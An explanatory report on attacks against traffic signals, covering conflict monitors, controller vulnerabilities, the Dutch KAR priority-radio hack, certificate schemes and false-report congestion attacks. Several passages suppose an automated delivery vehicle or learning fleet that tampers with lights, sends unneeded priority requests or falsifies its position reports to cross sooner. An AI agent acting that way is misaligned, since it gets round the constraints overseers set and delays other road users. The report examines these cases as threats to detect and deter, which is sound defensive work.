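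The weaknesses were worse in combination because each device accepted anything sent to it over the network. An attacker who got in at one point could therefore reach every junction. The paper recommends designing each device as though the network were as open as the public internet, so that it checks where every command comes from.

With the agency's cooperation, the researchers tested their access at a real junction and changed its lights on command. They could change how long a light lasted, move the junction to its next phase, or freeze it in its current state.

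An intruder could not keep conflicting green or yellow lights showing, or cut a yellow or red below its minimum length, because the conflict monitor responded by making the junction flash. Ghena and colleagues concluded that the danger would have been far greater without the monitor. Its designers had been thinking about faulty controllers, but their caution also made it useful against intruders. The paper contrasts it with another device that some of the same researchers had studied, in which software could override the electronic safety controls. An accidental fault would be unlikely to trigger that override, but an intruder could use it on purpose. A protective circuit therefore has to be completely isolated from the software it guards against.

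When the researchers reported the flaws, the controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed the accepted industry standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security."

### Harmful patterns that the monitor permits

The rule table covers only which lights may show together, so the monitor does not check whether the pattern makes sense for traffic. If a junction shows red in every direction, no forbidden pair is lit, and the monitor does not intervene while queues build up. It also permits very short greens, and it has no information about neighbouring junctions, so it cannot detect timings that make drivers stop at every light along a road.

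Bad timing of this sort would look like ordinary poor management, so someone who made timings worse on purpose might go unsuspected for a long time. Ghena and colleagues cite an estimate from Boston that better timings at 60 junctions in one district would save $1.2 million a year in travel time, safety, emissions and energy. Deliberately bad timings might impose costs on a similar scale.

The paper also describes traffic lights that turn green ahead of a driver and return to normal after she passes, much as they do for an ambulance with emergency priority. This would serve the delivery vehicle in the earlier example. The monitor would not intervene if the change were orderly, because the lights would show only permitted combinations, with yellow and red intervals of the proper length.

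A penalty based on collision risk has the same gap. In the earlier example, it deterred the vehicle from changing the light only when the other road still had a green, a case the conflict monitor already prevents.

### A fault that anyone can cause from a distance

The fail-safe state creates a different problem, because an intruder can trigger it remotely. Attempting a forbidden combination of lights won't produce that combination, but it will make the junction flash until the agency sends a technician to restore normal service. Ghena and colleagues point out that an intruder could disable signals faster than technicians could reach them. The agency would notice quickly, but its only remedy might be to cut the network links between junctions.

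Ning and colleagues estimated the work needed to recover from an intruder who disables the control software on 400 controllers at once and locks the engineers out. If each repair takes an hour on site and ten people have the skill to do it, each of them needs 40 hours, or a full working week. At $40 an hour, the labour comes to $16,000, excluding the cost of a week's congestion. Resetting a conflict monitor should be quicker than repairing a controller's software, but it also requires a trip to the site.

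A remote reset would shorten these outages, but it would also let an intruder clear the fault and try again, and it would let a genuine fault recur without anyone looking inside the cabinet. Requiring a person to be present is a form of access control that makes outages longer. It is better to intervene earlier, by making it hard for an outsider to reach the controller at all. Ghena and colleagues recommended encrypting the radio links, blocking unnecessary network traffic and keeping software up to date. They thought changing the default passwords would be the simplest and most effective measure.

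Flashing lights may also benefit an agent that wants to get past a red light. At the T-junction where the Michigan team ran its tests, the fail-safe state was flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road. A vehicle stopped at a red on the main road would gain from a fault because it could proceed with caution instead of waiting. The delivery vehicle lost nothing when an attempt to change the light failed, but here a failed attempt could save it time. Flashing red in all directions, the response Ning and colleagues describe, reduces this gain because every vehicle has to stop, but it also delays everyone on the busier road.

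### From solder to rewritable memory

In the Michigan study, Ghena and colleagues assumed that the intruder never opened the cabinet, but they acknowledged that someone who did could remove the protective equipment and create green lights in every direction. Ning and colleagues, at Wayne State University in Detroit, examined this possibility in a 2019 study. They set up an older type of cabinet in their own laboratory and also worked in a local municipality's test laboratory, which had cabinets of a newer type.

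The older cabinet used the soldered card. The newer one stored the permitted combinations on a memory chip in a plastic key, shaped like a house key, which an engineer prepared and plugged into the monitor. If the key was missing, the junction flashed, so the designers had kept the principle that any combination not explicitly permitted is forbidden. But the chip was rewritable and unencrypted, and nothing checked whether the person changing its contents was authorized.

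With direct access to the municipality's test equipment, the researchers made laboratory lamps show green in all directions. As far as they knew, nobody had demonstrated this before. They reported their findings to the municipality, which patched its vulnerable cabinets and warned neighbouring counties.

The newer monitor keeps better records than the older unit, including voltages, temperatures and access to the cabinet, and an engineer can presumably prepare a memory key faster than a soldered card. Both designs rely on the cabinet door to keep people out, since someone who got inside could also resolder a card. The newer design's main disadvantages are that a memory key takes less effort to alter and the change is harder to see. Changing a card requires careful manual work on a circuit board, where an inspector can see every wire, while an altered memory key looks the same as a correct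 one until someone reads its contents.

Ning and colleagues suggest that manufacturers give their configuration software only to verified customers. This would make tampering less convenient, but only as long as no copy leaks. A stronger design would have the monitor accept rules only if they carried the road agency's digital signature, a cryptographic mark that outsiders cannot forge. The rules could also be stored on a memory chip that, like the soldered card, nobody can rewrite after its first use, although someone could still replace the chip.

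A second flaw found in the laboratory is harder to fix. Conflicting green lights came on and the monitor did not make the junction flash, even though its rules were unchanged. Soldering the rules in place does not prevent this, because the wires only determine which pairs are forbidden and the monitor still has to recognise a forbidden pair when one appears. Ghena and colleagues had said that this kind of protection requires both reliable detection and the ability to override the controller. The result weakens their finding that the monitor keeps conflicting greens off the road. It also suggests that manufacturers should test monitors against deliberate interference as well as ordinary breakdowns.

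### Cameras and unwatched alarms

If the rule table is only as safe as the cabinet, the cabinet's lock matters a good deal. In the municipality that Ning and colleagues studied, one type of key opened every cabinet, so a single lost or copied key would have exposed all of them. Separate keys would have limited the damage but been somewhat less convenient for the technicians.

Monitoring may offset less of this weakness than it should. Ghena and colleagues expected that anyone opening a cabinet would risk being seen from the road or by a camera, but in the municipality covered by the Wayne State study, 475 of the 750 junctions with signals (63 per cent) had no cameras.

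The newer cabinets could also detect an open door. The controller logged the event and forwarded the log in batches to save network capacity, so an alarm would have reached the traffic centre late. The municipality told the researchers that nobody was monitoring the door alarms at any of its 750 junctions, so the delay made no difference in practice.

In the delivery example, catching about 6 per cent of tampering was enough to deter it at a 40-second light. Cameras at 37 per cent of junctions could easily reach that rate if somebody reviewed the pictures and could trace the person responsible. A door alarm detects nothing if nobody watches it, and even a watched alarm misses an agent that comes in over the network.

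Use of that route is also poorly recorded. In *Mitigation of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities for Traffic Control Infrastructure*, Kourtellis, Lin and colleagues (2025) knew of no traffic controller that logged unauthorised remote connections. They thought detailed logging might be difficult on equipment that has to respond in real time, but that simpler records should be practical. Other companies have begun to sell firewalls and intrusion detectors that can watch a controller from outside. These devices also keep records that software on the controller cannot edit.

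Cameras and door sensors usually report over the same network as the rest of the signal system. When a link fails, the traffic centre receives nothing from the junctions beyond it and can't tell whether a cabinet door is open. An agency that relies on these devices has to treat lost contact as a possible alarm and check the cabinets afterwards.

### Warnings and fixes since 2023

In January 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of weaknesses similar to those the Michigan team found in 2014. They were in EOS, traffic control software made by the American company Econolite and used in the United States and Canada. CISA's revised warning, *Econolite EOS (Update A)* (2023), describes missing access controls and weak protection of stored passwords. It gives the more serious flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and warns that a remote intruder without a password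 could gain "full control over traffic lights". Econolite advised customers to install the latest version and keep the equipment off the public internet. CISA knew of no public attack tools aimed at these flaws.

"Full control" needs qualifying, because the flaws were in the controller's software and the advisory does not discuss the conflict monitor. A working monitor would still have switched the junction to its fail-safe flashing state for most forbidden combinations of lights, so the more likely effects were bad timing, lights that favoured one driver, and junctions stuck flashing.

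In July 2023 the US Department of Transportation issued guidance on what a secure controller should have. Gabel, Sames and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Security Control Set for Traffic Signal Controllers*, selected suitable measures from NIST's general security catalogue and assigned each one to the manufacturer, the road agency or both. Several of them address problems that the two university teams had found:

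- The cabinet should lock, and its most important parts should both resist tampering and reveal it.
- The agency should receive a notification when someone opens the cabinet without permission.
- The controller should protect its timing settings against unauthorised changes.
- Logs should go to a physically separate system.
- After a failure, the controller should keep running some signal programme if it can, even a poor one, and flash only in the worst cases.

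The last of these would reduce the number of junctions that need a visit after a controller failure. It would not help when the conflict monitor detects a forbidden combination, because flashing is then the correct response.

The guidance also calls for a conceptually simple design, which is similar to Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the checking mechanism completely. However, the standard cabinet it describes uses the rewritable design, with all the monitor's settings on a memory key. The requirement for tamper protection could cover that key if an agency counts it among the important parts.

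The control set is voluntary. Gabel and colleagues call it a starting point from which each agency chooses controls that fit its budget and the risk it will accept. They add that agencies are seldom willing or able to spend money on securing older equipment, and that replacing it may be more efficient. They expect a new controller to have enough computing power for about ten years in the field, so an insecure one could stay in use for a long time.

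In 2024, Kourtellis and colleagues at the University of South Florida tested six controllers sold by six manufacturers for Florida's transport department. They updated each controller to the latest software they could install before testing it. They found 20 weaknesses and reported them privately, and five manufacturers responded with plans for repairs.

| Manufacturer | Weaknesses found | Response |
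|---|---|---|
| Yunex | 6 | Patch in preparation for some, without a date; left customers to manage the rest |
| Oriux | 5 | Repairs planned, with a date (May 2025) for only some of them |
| Cubic | 4 | Repairs planned for early 2025 |
| Econolite | 3 | All repaired in a preview version |
| Q-Free | 1 | Repair planned by mid-2025 |
| McCain | 1 | Acknowledged the report but never answered it |

Econolite's three weaknesses were in a later version of EOS than the one that fixed the flaws CISA had warned about. The researchers installed the preview version and confirmed that it removed all three. For the other manufacturers, the table shows what they planned to do as of July 2025, when the study was published.

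Yunex's response raises the question, which also came up in Michigan, of whether the manufacturer or the road agency should be responsible for turning protections on. Yunex argued that customers should disable risky features or manage the risk themselves. Kourtellis and colleagues objected that a controller should be secure as delivered. The Michigan case supports them, since that agency owned controllers with user-level access control and had never enabled it. The municipality in the Wayne State study also had not known about one of the ways to log in to its own controllers, so it could not have chosen to disable it.

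The Florida team therefore wrote specifications that gave manufacturers more of the work. A controller should require a login on every interface, require its owner to replace the default password at first startup, slow down repeated password guesses and leave unneeded services off. The team also wrote six tests that a technician without security training can run with free software. The state's testing laboratory wanted to add the specifications to its approval process for new controllers, which would give manufacturers a commercial reason to comply.

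Industry standards have been slower to change. During a demonstration of the tests in 2024, the laboratory's staff pointed out that the national communication standard for signals still required an old, insecure protocol. Ten years earlier, the manufacturer whose product the Michigan team studied had blamed the standard for the product's weaknesses. The organisations behind the main controller standard were working on a companion cybersecurity standard.

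The Florida tests covered only the controller. The researchers left out the door alarm because it belongs to the cabinet, and they did not test the conflict monitor. A manufacturer could therefore fix all 20 weaknesses and still sell the controller for use in a cabinet with a rewritable rule table and an alarm that nobody watches.

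## Traffic signals that change on request from a vehicle

The Michigan researchers had to get into a road agency's network to make a light turn green. Many ambulances and buses can change a light with the road authority's permission, by sending the junction a message as they approach. Traffic engineers call this preemption when an emergency vehicle interrupts the normal sequence, and priority when a bus gets a milder adjustment, such as a few extra seconds of green. It is the closest everyday parallel to an agent changing its own constraint, because the vehicle facing the red light also triggers the change. The arrangement works as long as only the intended vehicles can send these requests. In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of signals also respond to requests from outsiders, and replacing the equipment will take until about 2030.

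### How a request differs from a command

A device carries out a command. It weighs a request against its own rules, and may delay or refuse it. Smets (2025), in *The Role of C-ITS in Reducing Emergency Service Travel Time*, a master's thesis at Hasselt University in Belgium, describes how the country's newest signals handle a request from an emergency vehicle:

1. An app or a unit in the vehicle sends the request, up to five minutes before the vehicle arrives.
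2. A central validator checks that the request is technically sound and fits the priority rules. If it doesn't, the vehicle receives a refusal.
3. Software at the junction decides whether to grant the request, given the traffic there.
4. The traffic light controller switches the lamps and prevents unsafe situations.
5. When the vehicle crosses the stop line, it cancels the request and the junction returns to its normal sequence.

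A separate program checks the messages for delays and tracks how many requests the system rejects.

Even an ambulance with the highest priority has to wait for the clearance times. These include the yellow light and the all-red interval, when every road has a red light so that vehicles already in the junction can leave. In the case Smets studied, motor traffic had a minimum green of 5 seconds and pedestrians needed 15 seconds to clear the road, so a request had to arrive at least 20 seconds ahead of the vehicle. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers 333 metres in that time, but an older short-range link reaches about 100 metres, or 6 seconds of travel.

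A false request is therefore weaker than the commands the Michigan team sent. It can bring forward a green in one direction, but it cannot shorten the yellow or turn conflicting lights green together. The controller's remaining rules prevent collisions but do little to prevent unfair delay. It is much less clear that the controller would reject a false request. Smets cites a 2025 study in Ghent that recorded the signals emergency vehicles met at eight junctions. At seven, the light was green on an average of 97.8 per cent of passages, and at the eighth, which had a technical fault, on 82.9 per cent. Some of those lights would have been green anyway, but a sender the system takes for an ambulance can evidently expect a green almost every time.

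### What an early green costs other drivers

Smets measured that delay in a simulation of the Tiensepoort, a busy junction on the ring road around Leuven, using real traffic counts from peak hours. An emergency vehicle always entered from the same road and then turned left, turned right or went straight on. Preemption cut its average travel time from 75.33 to 47.45 seconds, or 37 per cent.

Other traffic on the emergency vehicle's road was hardly affected, since it shared the green light. Drivers on the other three roads waited longer, and queues there grew by an average of 13 metres. Drivers turning right from the city centre were delayed most, with their average travel time rising by 47.56 seconds, from 198.52 to 246.08. Smets gives the average added delay on the three roads as 8.84 seconds, but that figure also includes the road the emergency vehicle used. Without that road, the thesis's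 figures average about 12 seconds.

If the delivery vehicle from the earlier example obtained the same treatment, it would save about 28 seconds. If each driver on the other roads lost 12 seconds, the total loss would exceed the gain once three of them had to wait, and at rush hour many more would. The simulation covers one junction and leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, which Smets warns may make the benefits look too large.

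Signal preemption makes ambulance journeys safer as well as faster. Belgian law lets an emergency vehicle with its warning signals on pass a red light, provided it first stops completely and endangers nobody. Crews without preemption have to do this more often, and it is dangerous. Smets cites estimates that emergency vehicles running red lights contribute to 164 deaths a year in Europe, and that priority at junctions more than halves the risk of crossing them.

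### The Dutch radio system

Dutch emergency vehicles and buses have requested green lights since 2005 through a system called KAR, from the Dutch for "short-range radio". In 2024, security researcher Alwin Peppels showed that he could use it to turn a red light green remotely, without being an emergency service. He presented his findings on 2 October at the One Conference in The Hague. DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* (2024) puts the number of vulnerable signals in the tens of thousands, and notes that newer types are safe because they work on different systems. According to heise online's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*, the weakness can be exploited over long distances and can affect several junctions at once.

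heise online compares the danger to a film scene in which a hacker turns every light in a city green and causes chaos. That is probably too dramatic, provided that the controllers treat the radio message as a request. Long queues are more likely, and a real ambulance could be stuck in one of them.

Autoblog.nl's *Tienduizenden stoplichten in Nederland hackbaar tot minstens 2030* reports that a software update cannot remove the weakness and that all the lights need physical replacement. heise online explains that the radio receivers are often in separate boxes and the lights themselves can stay, so the work may be somewhat smaller. The equipment in every ambulance, fire engine and bus also has to change, because a junction can check who is asking only if the vehicle can prove its identity.

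*IT en OT living apart together*, an opinion piece by van Lierop, a technology company's chief technology officer, cites the broadcaster RTL Nieuws as reporting that the phase-out of KAR began in 2016. The 2030 date was therefore not a response to Peppels's disclosure, which came eight years into the fourteen-year programme and doesn't seem to have shortened it.

### Progress on the replacement

The successor is Talking Traffic, a programme that the Dutch infrastructure ministry, regional authorities and private companies started in 2016. Vehicles send their requests over the internet through a central data platform, and the signal sends back a response.

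Pitane Blue (2020) reported in December that ambulances were the first Dutch emergency service to arrange a national link to these signals, with the connection due in early 2021. The fire service followed about five years later. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Kamerbrief Voortgang Digitaal Stelsel Mobiliteitsdata en Europese wetgeving* (2026), a January letter from the infrastructure minister to parliament, says the link will make more than 2,300 fire vehicles in 20 of the country's safety regions visible to the new signals. Security Management's *Slimme verkeerslichten helpen de brandweer sneller en veiliger op weg* puts the total number of regions at 25 and describes trials in Helmond and Deventer ahead of a national rollout in the spring. It adds that not all signals can take part yet.

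Buses have been slower to switch to the new system. DOVA, the public transport authorities' organisation, set out the conditions for retiring the old one, KAR, in *Prioriteitsverlening voor openbaar vervoer via intelligente verkeersregelinstallaties (iVRI’s)* (2023). The new system must first be shown in practice to work as well as KAR, and every public transport vehicle that uses the junction must have joined it. At that time buses took part only in scattered trials. One unsolved problem was how to handle a bus stop between the bus and the junction, since a bus that requests a green light and then stops for passengers wastes it. In a four-month trial, Provincie Noord-Holland found that the new method worked but needed several more functions before it could replace KAR.

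These conditions are reasonable for passengers, but they prolong the weakness. If a junction with the new system keeps its old receiver for the last few unconverted buses, an outsider can still use that receiver. Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor was that there should be no way around it. The minister's letter reports the number of connected vehicles, which is therefore a poor measure of security. The number of KAR receivers that road authorities have switched off would be a better one.

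The new system has also had weaknesses. *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) reports that two researchers from the security company Zolder made bicycle lights turn green for cyclists who were not there. One of them, Wesley Neelen, said the lights "did not check if we were who we were supposed to be". Ten local councils had installed that system, and part of it was still in testing. A vehicle with a genuine account can still request a green light it does not need, so DOVA overstated the protection when it wrote three years later that security, authorisation and authentication made misuse of the new chain impossible.

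van Lierop makes a broader objection, that adding functions and connections to equipment such as traffic signals makes it more vulnerable and harder to manage. KAR needed a transmitter and a receiver. The new chain also has several computers between the vehicle and the junction, and a fault in a shared one could affect signals across the country, well beyond the range of any radio. The central platform does make it possible to check and record every request in one place, which KAR never offered. On balance the change is an improvement, provided that the controller at the junction keeps its power to refuse.

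### What a legal ban can do

Some traffic signals in North America respond to infrared light from an approaching vehicle, and heise online mentions a hobbyist who influenced them. Congress made unauthorised use of such equipment a federal crime in August 2005. Under section 39 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, someone who uses a signal-changing transmitter without authority faces a fine, up to six months in prison, or both. Knowingly selling one to an unqualified user carries up to a year in prison. The law defines a transmitter as "any mechanism" that can alter a signal's timing or sequence, regardless of the technology.

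Among human drivers, the ban on selling transmitters probably prevents more misuse than the ban on using them. Few people could build one, and a driver who uses one is hard to catch because the signal change looks normal.

An automated fleet is different because it repeats the same act many times. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each change 20 lights a day and save 35 seconds each time. The operator gains about 194 hours of driving time a day, and a single modest fine would be a minor expense. But if each of those 20,000 changes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered on a given day is about 86 per cent. The ban could therefore deter a fleet operator far more reliably than a private motorist, if one discovery led investigators to the vehicles' records and the penalty reflected every use they found there.

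A liable operator could give its vehicles no means of sending priority requests, or record every message they send to a signal. The law is less clear if a vehicle's software learned to send these requests on its own. The U.S. Code requires that a seller act "knowingly" but does not use the word for the offence of unauthorised use, and a court would have to decide whether a company had made use of a transmitter if it did not know its vehicles were using it. An operator who might escape liability through ignorance would have a reason not to check what its vehicles send, so regulators would do better to require the records in advance.

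The law also exempts people acting for a public agency, or for a private company authorised by law to provide services such as policing, ambulances or public transport. The exemption depends on who the user works for, and the text does not mention an emergency. A driverless-taxi company with a public transport contract might qualify for some of its trips, and the road authority would then have to decide which of its requests to grant.

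### Checking who asks and why

Road authorities can restrict requests in several ways. The table compares how well each would work alone against three kinds of misuse.

| Remedy | Outsider posing as an ambulance | Delivery vehicle using its own account | Ambulance with no emergency | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the sender | Stops it | No effect | No effect | New equipment in vehicles and at junctions |
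| Limit which roles may ask | No effect | Stops it | No effect | Keeping the list of roles up to date |
| Limit how often | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it | May refuse a second ambulance |
| Check dispatch records | Stops most of it | Stops it | Stops it | Relies on prompt, accurate records |
| Remove the function | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Slower and riskier emergency journeys |

Authentication comes first because most of the other safeguards depend on it. A list of permitted roles does little if anyone can claim to be an ambulance, and a limit on each vehicle's requests fails if a sender can keep changing its identity. In the Dutch bus system, an operator's data feed must pass an authentication check before its buses can make requests, and only certified providers may pass requests to the central platform. Digital certificates can similarly authenticate messages that vehicles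 send directly to a signal.

The road authority sets rules for each junction, and DOVA explains that the system may send no request for a bus if those rules do not cover the bus's direction or if its punctuality does not justify one. The Dutch programme can also give priority to freight vehicles, so a delivery vehicle there could have a legitimate way to request a green light, at a low priority and subject to refusal by the controller. This gives the vehicle less reason to tamper, though some reason remains whenever its request is refused.

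Limits on frequency are the weakest of these measures against small-scale misuse. If a busy ambulance crosses 30 equipped junctions in a shift, a limit that never obstructs it would also allow a dishonest vehicle 30 early greens. A limit at the junction is more useful because, if the controller has to serve the other roads before it grants another request, false messages cannot hold those roads at red indefinitely. The junction would need an exception for several fire engines travelling to the same fire.

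Dispatch records can show whether a vehicle has a reason to hurry, which authentication cannot. The control room creates the record, so a vehicle cannot justify a request just by declaring an emergency. Dutch buses already undergo a similar check, because the software that prepares their requests combines each bus's position with its timetable and route. For fire engines, *Uitwerking gezamenlijke voorzieningen Talking Traffic voor hulpdiensten*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, describes a shared cloud service that links vehicle positions to Talking Traffic. A check against the list of current incidents could be added to that service. Five minutes' notice leaves ample time for this check, but the 6 seconds that a short-range link provides would leave very little.

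The difficult cases are real emergencies without a record, such as a police patrol that comes across a crash. The system could grant these requests and have someone review them afterwards, which replaces access control with monitoring for a small group of trusted vehicles. It could also refuse them. A wrong refusal would delay the crew by about 28 seconds at a junction like the one in Leuven, and they could still stop and then cross carefully on red. Dutch fire crews have to be ready for this anyway. Herman ter Beek, who leads the project for the fire service, told Security Management that drivers must keep looking around them and remain responsible for a safe journey.

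Removing the function entirely would be hard to justify where ambulances depend on it, because crossing on red is risky. Removing it only from KAR is more practical. Where the emergency services have already moved to the new system, a road authority could switch off the old receiver before the last buses are ready. This would slow bus journeys for a time but close the weakness before 2030.

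## Traffic signals that rely on what connected vehicles report

Some newer traffic signals plan their timing from the position and speed that every connected vehicle nearby broadcasts, so a vehicle influences the lights just by reporting where it is. An ambulance, by contrast, has to request a green light, and the road authority can decide which vehicles may make requests. A vehicle can tamper with the newer signals by sending false reports, without opening a cabinet or breaking into a network. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) found that false reports from one vehicle could nearly triple the total delay at a simulated junction.

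### From the vehicle's radio to the signal plan

Vehicles and roadside equipment exchange vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) messages over radio or cellular networks. The most common is the basic safety message, which a connected vehicle broadcasts ten times a second. According to *A machine learning based scheme for enhancing the detection of position falsification*, it gives the vehicle's location, speed, acceleration and heading, and short-range radio carries it roughly 300 to 1,000 metres. Other vehicles use it for safety functions such as blind-spot warnings, and a radio at the junction, called a roadside unit, can also receive it.

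According to Utah's transport department (Utah DOT, 2026), a connected intersection also broadcasts the current state and timing of its lights, a map of its lanes, and corrections that help vehicles work out their position. Software in the vehicle uses these messages to warn the driver when necessary.

Chen and colleagues studied the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which the US Department of Transportation sponsored. Before each stage of the signal cycle, I-SIG gathers the latest vehicle reports, estimates when each vehicle will reach the stop line, and calculates how long each direction should stay green. It then sends the plan to the signal controller, whose hardware still enforces minimum and maximum green times. In tests on real roads in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, I-SIG reduced total delay by 26.6 per cent.

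### What a signature proves

Without protection, anyone with a radio could send messages from vehicles that don't exist. To prevent this, the US system puts a digital signature on every message, in a format set by the IEEE 1609.2 standard. The certificates for these signatures come from the Security Credential Management System (SCMS). *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes its design, which an industry partnership developed under an agreement with USDOT.

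Each vehicle signs its messages with a secret key. A receiver checks the signature using the matching certificate, which an authority has signed. If the check succeeds, the receiver knows that the message came from the holder of a certified key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

A certificate also lists the kinds of message its holder may sign. An ambulance's certificate can include permission to request priority, which an ordinary car's certificate omits. This restriction doesn't protect I-SIG, because I-SIG plans signal timing from basic safety messages, which every connected car needs permission to send.

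To protect privacy, the SCMS gives each car a stock of short-lived certificates that do not identify the owner, and the car switches between them often. If a car signed its messages with the same certificate for years, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it around a city. A signal can still verify that a message comes from a legitimate vehicle without identifying which one.

This makes revocation harder, because the system has to cancel a set of certificates that outsiders cannot connect to one another. The SCMS divides the knowledge needed to do this among several organisations. The diagram in USDOT's *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* includes two linkage authorities, a misbehaviour authority and a separate signer for the revocation list. Every certificate contains a number derived from secrets that the two linkage authorities hold, and neither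 authority can trace a car alone. Vehicles and roadside units report suspicious messages to the misbehaviour authority. If it decides to revoke a car, it obtains that car's current secrets from both linkage authorities and has them published on the revocation list. Receivers can then recognise and reject all the car's remaining certificates.

Each secret generates the next one through a one-way function H, which is easy to compute forwards and impractical to reverse:

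$$s_{i+1} = H(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the secret for period $i$. Someone who learns this week's secret can calculate next week's but not last week's. Publishing it therefore exposes the car's future certificates without revealing where the car has been.

Revocation is slow because somebody has to notice the false messages, the authority has to judge the evidence, and the new list has to reach every receiver. In the Michigan simulations, one vehicle jammed a road in less than 20 minutes.

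The certificates may also be weaker than their designers intended. In *Highway to Hack*, Gesteira-Miñarro, Yoshizawa and colleagues (2026) examined the corresponding European standards and proposed repairs for several gaps, some of which could let a sender pose as another vehicle or as several at once. Even perfect certificates would leave the main problem unsolved, because a signature verifies who sent a message but not whether its contents are true. *VeReMi Extension* gives this as the reason for building separate detection systems, and *MoFed-Guard* notes that the problem applies to faulty vehicles as well as malicious ones. For example, a car whose satellite receiver is off by 50 metres will still send the wrong position with a valid signature.

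### One vehicle at a simulated junction

Chen and colleagues assumed that the certificates worked and that nobody could break into the roadside equipment. Their attacker controlled a single vehicle, used its real certificate, and could lie only about its movements. The vehicle could be parked nearby.

A private motorist would need some skill to make a car send false data, because the data has to be inserted into the car's communication unit. The researchers compare this to unlocking a smartphone, which owners with physical access have done repeatedly. The operator of an automated fleet would find it easier, because it already controls the vehicles' software. An automated vehicle that learned by trial and error might misreport without anyone intending it, if its software could alter its reports and some alterations shortened its wait at the signal.

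The researchers first took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic at a typical American junction and measured the worst effect a single false report could have on each. With I-SIG's default settings, total delay rose in 99.9 per cent of the snapshots, by an average of 68.1 per cent. To compare this with having no I-SIG at all, they combined it with the 26.6 per cent saving from the road tests:

$$(1 - 0.266) \times (1 + 0.681) \approx 1.234$$

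Traffic would be 23.4 per cent worse than if the city had never installed the system. This comparison is rough because the improvement was measured at real junctions and the damage at a simulated one.

They then simulated a real junction near the University of Michigan for an hour at a time, with one vehicle sending false reports throughout. To make the traffic realistic, they had filmed the junction from 4 to 5 pm one day in May 2017 and counted the vehicles by hand. *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, the study's website, explains that a road test would have needed hundreds of real vehicles, which the team ruled out because of cost and ethics.

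The table shows how much total delay rose. I-SIG plans two stages ahead by default, and the researchers also tried five.

| Share of vehicles that send reports | Increase in delay, two stages | Increase in delay, five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

In the worst case, drivers' combined delay rose by about 55 hours in one hour of traffic. Queues of left-turning cars overflowed their lanes and blocked the lanes beside them. In one run with 75 per cent of vehicles connected, 22 per cent of drivers during the jam took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

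All of this happened within the limits that the controller enforces on green, yellow and red times, so a conflict monitor would not have intervened.

The study measured how much harm a vehicle could do to others, not how much time it could save for itself. The delivery vehicle from the earlier example is only trying to cross sooner, so it would gain nothing from an hour-long jam. Its false reports would probably delay other drivers much less than the table shows. They would also be harder to notice.

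### Why one report had so much influence

I-SIG tries to minimise the total delay of all the vehicles it knows about:

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the time when vehicle i is due to reach the junction, and $r_i$ is the time when the queue ahead of it clears and it can go. The sum covers more than 100 vehicles, so the researchers were surprised that a single one mattered.

They traced the problem to the developers' decision to limit the plan to two stages, which gives each direction only one turn. The developers did this because the plan has to be ready within the shortest green, usually 5 to 7 seconds, and the computers in roadside units are slow. Some vehicles may not fit into their direction's turn, so the software first looks for the plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved, then picks the one with the least delay from among them.

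Suppose one plan serves all 101 reported vehicles with a total delay of 5,000 seconds, and another serves 100 of them with a total delay of 3,000 seconds (these numbers are invented). I-SIG chooses the first plan. If the 101st vehicle's report is false, the other drivers lose 2,000 seconds for nothing. The rule sets no limit on how much it can delay other drivers to serve one more vehicle.

When the plan covers five stages, a vehicle that would hold up others if served now can wait for a later stage. This is why the increase in delay fell to 4.8 per cent when every vehicle was connected. A roadside computer fast enough to plan five stages would therefore have removed most of the weakness, although people don't usually think of processor speed as a security measure.

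The rest of the table has a different explanation. When fewer than 95 per cent of vehicles are connected, I-SIG uses the reports it receives to estimate how many unconnected vehicles are on the road. One false report can then change the estimate for many cars. Planning further ahead made the effect worse here, because I-SIG could repeatedly postpone the same real vehicles in favour of ones that did not exist.

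Chen and colleagues considered this the more urgent problem. They cite a USDOT estimate that, once all new cars had to be equipped, it would take 25 to 30 years for 95 per cent of vehicles to have the equipment. The department had only proposed that requirement at the time. Until then, the system would normally operate under the conditions in which it is easiest to mislead. They called for planning methods that are more robust during this period but did not offer one.

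Signals that learn their own timing have a similar weakness. Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, each under a controller trained by reinforcement learning. These controllers beat a fixed timing plan when vehicle counts were accurate, but they performed worse as the researchers added larger errors to the counts. The errors affected all four junctions at once, so the study doesn't show what one vehicle could do. Such controllers may also be difficult to certify. Engineers can calculate how badly some traditional signals will perform when their data deteriorate, but Stern and Kiani note that no such guarantee exists for the learned ones.

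A fixed plan ignores vehicle reports, which makes it a natural fallback. If I-SIG does cut delay by 26.6 per cent, switching it off raises delay by about 36 per cent compared with I-SIG working properly. That increase is substantial, but well below most of those in the table. A vehicle could still force the switch by sending obviously false reports, but it could not raise delay above its level before the city installed the system.

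### Checking reports against physics and other vehicles

Misbehaviour detection is a form of monitoring that looks for false messages with valid signatures. The simplest version is a plausibility check, which tests whether a report could be true. For example, a report that a car moved 200 metres in a tenth of a second would fail.

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes two checks on the position a vehicle reports. The receiver drops a report if the stated position is too far away for the radio signal to have reached it. It also uses the radio signal to estimate the sender's distance, and drops the report if the stated position disagrees by more than a set tolerance. If the estimate is 100 metres and the tolerance is 30 per cent, the receiver accepts any position between 70 and 130 metres away. A smaller tolerance would catch smaller lies but reject more honest reports, because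 the distance estimates are noisy.

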